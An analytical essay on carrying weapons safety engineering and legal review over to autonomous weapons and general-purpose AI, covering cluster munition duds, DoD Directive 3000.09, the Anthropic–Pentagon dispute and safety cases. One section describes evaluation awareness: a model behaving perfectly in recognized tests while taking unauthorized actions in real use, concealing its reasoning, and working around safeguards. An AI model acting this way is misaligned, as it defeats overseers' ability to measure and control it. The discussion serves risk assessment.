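It is unclear whether either office has to deal with the dud. By the time it kills the farmer, it has long since left the army's inventory, so safety engineers may no longer be responsible for it. The lawyers mainly consider the intended effect, an explosion among enemy troops, which the United States regards as lawful. They could reasonably consider duds too, because a failure rate of several percent is predictable, which makes duds an expected effect of normal use. In that case, they should ask whether an army can limit the harm from duds as the law requires.

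The Pentagon dealt with the problem mainly through policy. In June 2008 it decided that after 2018 US forces would not use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded "after arming", so submunitions that never armed did not count toward the limit. These are probably less dangerous, but a farmer who finds an unexploded submunition cannot safely tell whether it armed.

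In November 2017, with too few replacements available, the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline. It kept its older cluster munitions and let senior commanders approve their use. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent limit or have features that make duds less dangerous.

In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells that, according to the Pentagon, had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. Earlier Pentagon figures for similar shells were 14 percent or more. The difference is large for a common type of shell that carries 72 submunitions:

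| Failure rate | Expected duds from 1,000 shells |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (the 2008 limit) | 720 |
| 2.35 percent (the 2023 claim) | About 1,700 |
| 14 percent (earlier figures) | About 10,000 |

Even with a 1 percent dud rate, a single shell has about a 52 percent chance of leaving at least one dud if its submunitions fail independently. Soft ground and vegetation can raise the rate, so tests on hard ground may underestimate it.

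More than 100 states have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most of these weapons. The negotiators exempted only a few designs, which must have fewer than ten submunitions, each of them heavy, able to detect a single target, and equipped to destroy or deactivate itself. They did not set a permitted failure rate. A reviewer can check these design requirements, like those in the fuze standard, without waiting for failure statistics.

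The United States has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its officials have argued that an army without cluster munitions would have to fire many more ordinary shells, which could do more damage. That may be true during the battle, but the comparison should also include the years spent clearing unexploded submunitions afterwards.

### Autonomous weapons need both reviews

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes safety engineering and legal review conditions of the same approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has switched it on. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development. Before it enters service, it needs a second approval from the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

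Each time, the officials must verify that the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The first legal review is preliminary. The directive also applies MIL-STD-882E to the weapon's hardware and software.

The two jobs overlap in the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", the event that engineers are trying to prevent. The term covers attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, as well as harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a drone hits the right tank but kills ten people on a bus beside it, engineers cannot tell whether the drone failed until someone decides whether those deaths were within these limits. The directive's definition is clearer than MIL-STD-882E, which leaves it uncertain how to treat foreseen bystander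 deaths.

Senior approval is not required for supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks by shooting at equipment, which would probably exempt Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the requirement for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. A legislative measure summarized by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

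The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets to officers, who then use ordinary bombs, may fall outside it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear where AI agents that plan military operations fit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring much more command software under review and slow its introduction, but the misread display on the Vincennes is a good reason to review more than the missile.

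### Weapons that learn or receive updates

A weapon's software may change between its legal review and its use, whereas an artillery shell stays much the same. The directive therefore requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Lawyers must also review modifications, and testers must check that updates have not degraded critical safety features.

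Somebody has to decide which changes are substantial. Suppose a drone's target-recognition software gets an update every month, and each update changes its decision on 3 percent of a set of test images. No single update looks important, but if each one affects different images, the software will decide differently on 36 percent of them after a year. The directive as written handles this fairly well because it compares the new version with the one officials approved, not with last month's version. The program still has to keep a copy of the approved version and run the comparison.

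A weapon that kept learning in the field would be harder to review, because its behavior could change without anyone approving an update. It could start targeting a kind of vehicle that neither the engineers nor the lawyers had considered. The practical answer is probably to stop the learning before the weapon enters service and release later changes as numbered versions. However, a weapon that cannot adapt may be easier for an enemy to fool. The directive requires AI weapons to be quick to reprogram, so lawyers may also have to review changes quickly.

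In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that senators were also working on rules for autonomous weapons.

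### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's lawyers review weapons, but a general-purpose AI model is not a weapon until someone uses it as part of one. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who should decide which military uses of such a model are acceptable.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for firms that could expose military systems to sabotage.

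Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation and said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled the designation "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

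Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different kinds of argument. The company opposes autonomous weapons mainly because it considers today's models too unreliable for them. That is an engineering claim that testing can help settle, and the developer has useful evidence about it. Anthropic objects to surveillance on the grounds that the intended use would violate people's rights even if the model worked perfectly. That is closer to the question in a weapons review, which an AI developer has no special expertise in answering.

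The government was mainly worried about control. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear changes to Claude's design. Unlike a shell manufacturer, a company that hosts or updates a model might be able to make its product stop working after delivery.

The June memorandum is meant to rule this out. It requires contracts or other means to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with temporary exceptions. Notice of modifications would help the Pentagon's reviewers, who cannot reassess a model if they don't know it has changed.

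### Who judges the uses of a general-purpose model

Outside the military, nobody has quite the job of a weapons lawyer. Several groups judge some uses of AI models:

| Who judges | When | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its usage policy | Before and during use | People who run published or stolen weights |
| Police and courts, through criminal law | Usually after an offense | Users they cannot identify or reach, and harmful uses that are legal |
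| Governments, through export controls | Before a model or chip leaves the country | Misuse at home |
| Armed forces, through legal review | Before a weapon enters service | Civilian uses, and military software that does not count as a weapon |

Export controls on models have been unstable. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced unpublished weights, but it announced the rule's repeal that May, before most of it took effect.

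A full legal review of a model would be hard to begin, because the lawyers would first need to know the model's expected use. The Army can tell them what its shell is for, but a developer can only list common uses from its records, and customers will keep finding others. Even a good list would not address crime. If most customers used a model to find and repair software flaws, lawyers would approve it and count a criminal's use of it as misuse, which a weapons review largely sets aside.

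Some people nonetheless think developers should judge intended uses. Developers see how their models fail, and most of their customers have no legal office to review a planned use. The law may also be slow to address a new capability, as it was with blinding lasers. A developer that waited for a ban would be supplying something many people already considered unacceptable.

Others argue that these decisions belong to governments and users. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a company rarely knows the military facts behind a request. The Pentagon holds that private firms should not constrain military action. If each developer sets its own limits, the rules will depend on which firm wins the contract. The June memorandum places responsibility on commanders and agency heads, which makes sense because they decide how to use the system.

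For civilian customers, developers have the better case, because often nobody else will review the use in advance. For military customers, governments should decide what is lawful, but a company should still be free to refuse work it considers wrong or unsafe, as other suppliers can. The company should settle those limits before it signs the contract, because an army can plan for not having a model more easily than for a model that refuses an order during an operation.

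## Where the munitions precedent fails for general-purpose AI

The Army's lawyers and safety engineers both rely on knowing what a shell is for. Safety engineers also assume that the shell will stay with trained soldiers, that nobody will change its design without a review, and that it will behave the same way in a test as in a war. These assumptions hold well enough for munitions that engineers rarely have to defend them. Most are false or only partly true of a general-purpose AI model, though developers can sometimes make them hold if they accept drawbacks.

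### A known function

A shell has to explode at its target, and it gets there by a known route through depots, trucks and a gun. Analysts can follow that route and ask at each stage what might set the shell off.

A developer has no comparable specification for most of what a model can do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore discover many abilities by testing the finished model, and they can miss some. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some unexpected behavior appears only in tests that closely resemble real use. New tools can also create a hazard without any change to the model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly treats the boundary of frontier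 AI as moving with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings.

NVIDIA keeps a list of potential hazards drawn from incident reports and other sources, but it acknowledges in its safety framework that this approach suits a model with "a well-defined set of capabilities and a known use case" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). For frontier models, it names broad kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, whereas an analyst using MIL-STD-882E needs the specific conditions that could lead to a harm.

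Khlaaf proposes defining the function one application at a time. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. A developer would likewise assess a model separately for each intended use, considering who uses it, how they access it and whom it might harm. Khlaaf lists 17 sample areas of use, from law to human health. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard test for vehicles in general.

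This would work well for the hospital that checks prescriptions with a model. The hospital can say which drugs and patients are involved and what the nurse does with the answer, and analysts can then look for mishaps in the usual way. But a criminal will not stay within the assessed uses. To enforce the list, the developer would have to block every other use, and the model would no longer be general-purpose.

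MIL-STD-882E allows for surprises by requiring a new risk acceptance when new risks are discovered, and a hosted model is easier to restrict than a shell is to recall. But an attacker may discover a dangerous capability before the developer does.

### Purposes that leave no physical trace

A fuze senses acceleration and spin at the gun, seconds before the explosion it controls. A dangerous use of knowledge may leave no such sign. A vaccine researcher and someone hoping to start an outbreak might both ask how a virus escapes the immune system. Any harm would come months later, in a laboratory the developer cannot see. The would-be attacker could also split the project into harmless-looking questions and put them to several companies' models.

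Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile people. Misuse fits neither category neatly, because a hostile person uses an intact system to harm somebody else. She allows analysts to treat a threat as a type of hazard, which brings misuse into the analysis but does not help anyone tell a hostile questioner from a legitimate one.

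Sellers of other dangerous goods manage without knowing their customers' intentions. A company that sells explosives to quarries can check the buyer's license, and an AI developer could similarly check users' credentials for a few dangerous subjects. These checks would mostly burden honest people without institutional backing, such as students and independent security researchers.

### Custody and copies

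An army can count its munitions, and it screens and trains the people who handle them. But most AI models are consumer products that anyone with an account can use.

In one respect, though, a hosted model is under tighter control than a shell. The army has to hand a shell to the crew that fires it, but a developer keeps the model and sends customers only its answers, so the developer can record each use and cut off a customer within minutes.

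That control disappears once the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Even if a developer protects its own weights, others may publish models with the same capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, though the lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. If four months is roughly right, restricting a new capability will not keep it from the public for long unless the developers of open models hold it back too.

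Four months is short compared with the decades a munition can spend in storage. It could still be useful, since use control is partly meant to cause delay. If defenders get a model in January that finds software flaws, and attackers can download an equivalent in May, the defenders have had time to repair some of the flaws. A large software company might repair most of the flaws in its products, but a hospital would struggle to update every infusion pump. The delay is probably less useful against biological threats, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than four months.

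### A design that stays the same

A munitions board approves a particular design, and the program must return to the board if it changes the fuze. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using another firm's model may not control when that model changes. If a hospital tests its prescription checker thoroughly in March and the supplier updates the underlying model in April, the hospital's test results describe a model it no longer uses.

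Freezing the model would solve only part of this problem, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a talk giving Green's own views, quotes the Air Force's cover letter to a January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, which recognized this difficulty. The drafters wrote that software hazard analysis had long relied on "the premise of deterministic software", meaning software that always gives the same output for the same input. They said this premise no longer held and called 882E's guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included AI in its software safety process, but its method for deciding how much analysis an AI function needs was unfinished.

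Green also described 14 tasks that Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, proposed to fill this gap. They run from requirements through algorithm design to testing, and a program applies more of them when it needs more confidence in the AI function. The tasks suit AI better than a single approval at the end because they cover how developers built the system as well as how it performed.

Developers can also make models more stable than they usually are, for example by keeping an old version available unchanged and warning customers before retiring it. Lee and colleagues propose connecting safety claims to live measurements and updating the supporting argument whenever the model changes. But a completely frozen system would keep its weaknesses, including any newly discovered way past its safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the weights for customers who need stability while letting the developer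 correct the classifiers around the model.

### Behavior under test

An explosive burns the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may act differently if it detects signs of a test. Researchers call this tendency evaluation awareness. It is a current concern with the most capable systems and was AISI's main reservation about its own test of Astra.

Suppose a model takes an unauthorized action in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see an unauthorized action in about 1 of every 500 tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate. A fuze can't recognize a test, so three million tests would in principle be enough to establish its failure rate.

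A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that notices it is in a simulation might attack more freely when nothing real seems to be at stake. Testers may not know whether their result is too high or too low, so they can't simply add a safety margin. They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but this is only a partial remedy, since OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did.

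Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with what they observe in ordinary use. Anthropic's figure for how often Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards came from monitoring internal use, not from a staged test. But monitoring detects a harmful action only when the model takes it, and some actions are too dangerous to discover that way. For those, developers need barriers that would hold even if the test results were wrong.

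### One death and 100,000 deaths

Because 882E's highest severity category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, engineers cannot use it to rank a burned crewman against a lost ship. This is a nuisance for munitions but a much more serious problem for AI, where the same model might cause a local accident or help someone kill a great many people. Two hypothetical risks over the same period show what can happen:

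| | A wrong dose kills a patient | A user gets help causing a deadly outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 100,000 |
| Chance that it happens | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Rating under 882E | Serious | Medium |
| Who may accept the risk | The program executive officer, if the users agree | The program manager alone |
| Expected deaths | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The outbreak gets the lower rating and needs a less senior signature, although its expected death toll is 500 times higher.

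Adapting the MIL-STD-882 severity table to AI has not yet fixed its low threshold for the top category. In 2022, Khlaaf and four colleagues wrote new severity categories for language models that write code, and she reused them in her 2023 paper. The new categories omit the dollar thresholds and include harms such as radicalization and discrimination, but a single death is still enough to reach the top category.

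The remedy is fairly simple in principle. A program could probably add categories for hundreds or thousands of deaths, because the Department of Defense permits alternative tables if they derive from its own and have formal approval. Nuclear weapons engineers already work to separate, much stricter limits for an accidental nuclear explosion. The flaw is therefore in the standard matrix rather than in military safety practice as a whole.

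Nuclear power offers another model. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) revisit the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis in that field. Starr distinguished individual risk, now usually defined as one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought democratic governments weigh both.

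Khlaaf and Myers West nonetheless distrust the AI industry's emphasis on catastrophe. They argue that companies use speculative disasters and talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards for systems that can already kill people, especially in war. They also object that developers claim a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a numerical threshold.

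This second complaint is fair, and the 1 in 2 million figure in the table is also invented. But a poorly known probability is no reason to leave 100,000 deaths off the severity scale. Their first complaint is harder to defend for cyberattacks than when they wrote in April 2025, because AI agents have since broken into real organizations, though without causing anything close to mass casualties.

### Who answers for the damage

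The official who accepts the risk of a shell works for the state that owns it, and the people most exposed are usually that state's own soldiers. Before a test, the user representative, who comes from the command whose people and property are exposed, must agree to the more serious risks. By the same logic, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's agreement to run a test that it knew might reach Hugging Face's systems.

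An AI developer cannot easily follow this rule because most of the people at risk belong to no organization it could ask, and they may never have used the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think the deeper problem is that developers both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. Starr believed that experts in a democracy should only estimate risk. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore want public bodies to set the limits, though they concede that this can take years or decades. At the current pace, developers would release many models before public bodies agreed on the first limit.

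The precedent is weaker when a weapon harms foreign civilians, such as a farmer killed by a dud. But an AI company can be easier to sue than a foreign army. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that developers should be responsible for malfunctions they can foresee, since ordinary users have little chance of spotting them.

Lawsuits and insurance should protect reasonably well against a wrong dose, but less well against a disaster, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. The threat of a lawsuit over damage several times greater than the developer could pay deters it no more than the threat of one over damage just large enough to bankrupt it.

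### The dispute over borrowing from system safety

The case for applying military practice is strongest where the military uses the model. Khlaaf and Myers West want general models in defense systems to meet the same standards as other equipment. They argue that nobody can establish that a model is safe "in general", and that good scores on general tests are little evidence of whether it can identify a target.

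Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for AI risk assessment but considers fault trees unsuitable, because engineers developed them for parts that fail at random. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly finds that traditional hazard analysis works best when broken components cause accidents. It favors STPA, a hazard analysis method based on Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents.

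There is good reason to distrust failure rates for AI safeguards, including the hypothetical ones used earlier to compare them with fuzes. A metal lock in a fuze breaks at a fairly steady rate, while a classifier may miss one kind of request every time. The structure of the fault tree is still useful, because an analyst can see, without knowing how often either stage fails, that one missed request is enough to defeat a two-stage filter.

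Lee and colleagues think safety cases need further changes for frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Traditional safety cases depend on the system having clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. For AI, Lee and colleagues would also accept evidence such as a comparison with the system the model replaces, because there may be no agreed right answer to test against. One of their examples is a government system for evaluating bids.

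Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard for military AI, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their position is defensible for targeting, where a system with the same error rate as its crew could still make a new kind of mistake that nobody is watching for, and its victims cannot appeal. An AI that evaluates bids may be good enough if it errs no more often than the officials it replaces, because someone can appeal a bad decision.

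Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the value of safety cases altogether. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how developers reason, and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that his criticism applies to badly done safety cases. In established industries, engineers gather the evidence throughout development and keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

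Feakins and colleagues believe that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They think too many AI safety cases argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and testing is only one of many steps. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would be a comparable decision for AI. But an engine designer can usually explain why a blade will hold, and nobody can yet explain a large model's behavior in similar detail, so the comparison is limited.

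Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, takes the most skeptical position. He introduced Leveson's work to an AI audience in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and by 2025 he was calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. He relies on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the limits that physical materials impose on engineers, so designers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result.

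Dobbe accepts that a safe system can have unreliable components. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. An unreliable model could likewise be part of a safe system if something else caught its errors. For many safety-critical jobs, though, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyze. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a tool, but criminals can still use general-purpose models.

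### A narrow model for vetted users

Suppose a developer follows Dobbe's advice and builds a model that does nothing except look for flaws in infusion-pump software. It runs the model on its own computers and offers it only to pump manufacturers and hospital security teams that it has vetted. The hospital whose request Anthropic would probably block could use this model instead. Most of the munitions assumptions now hold better:

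| Assumption | How well it holds for the pump model |
|---|---|
| Known function | Well. Analysts can list the pumps, the users and what happens to each report |
| Visible legitimate use | Fairly well. The user can prove control of the pump before each search |
| Custody | Well, as long as nobody steals the weights |
| Stable design | Well. The developer can freeze a version and schedule its replacement |
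| No reaction to tests | Uncertain, though ordinary work and tests can look almost identical |
| Limited severity | Partly. One flaw could affect thousands of pumps |
| Accountability | Better. Contracts can assign responsibility, but patients are still outsiders |

A review board could assess this system much as it assesses a fuze. It could approve one version for one purpose, require a new review before the developer added another kind of device, and insist that a named executive at each hospital accept the remaining risk.

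How narrow the model is depends on how the developer makes it. Giving a general model extra training on pumps would be cheaper than training a small model from scratch, but the general model's other abilities would probably remain in its weights, as they often do after unlearning. It would then be narrow only as long as the software around it blocked other requests. Training a small model from scratch would be closer to designing a shell for one purpose, but that model might find fewer flaws, because knowledge of other software helps in understanding a pump. The developer could measure that loss by running both models on pumps with known defects, and the hospitals could then decide whether the narrower model was good enough.
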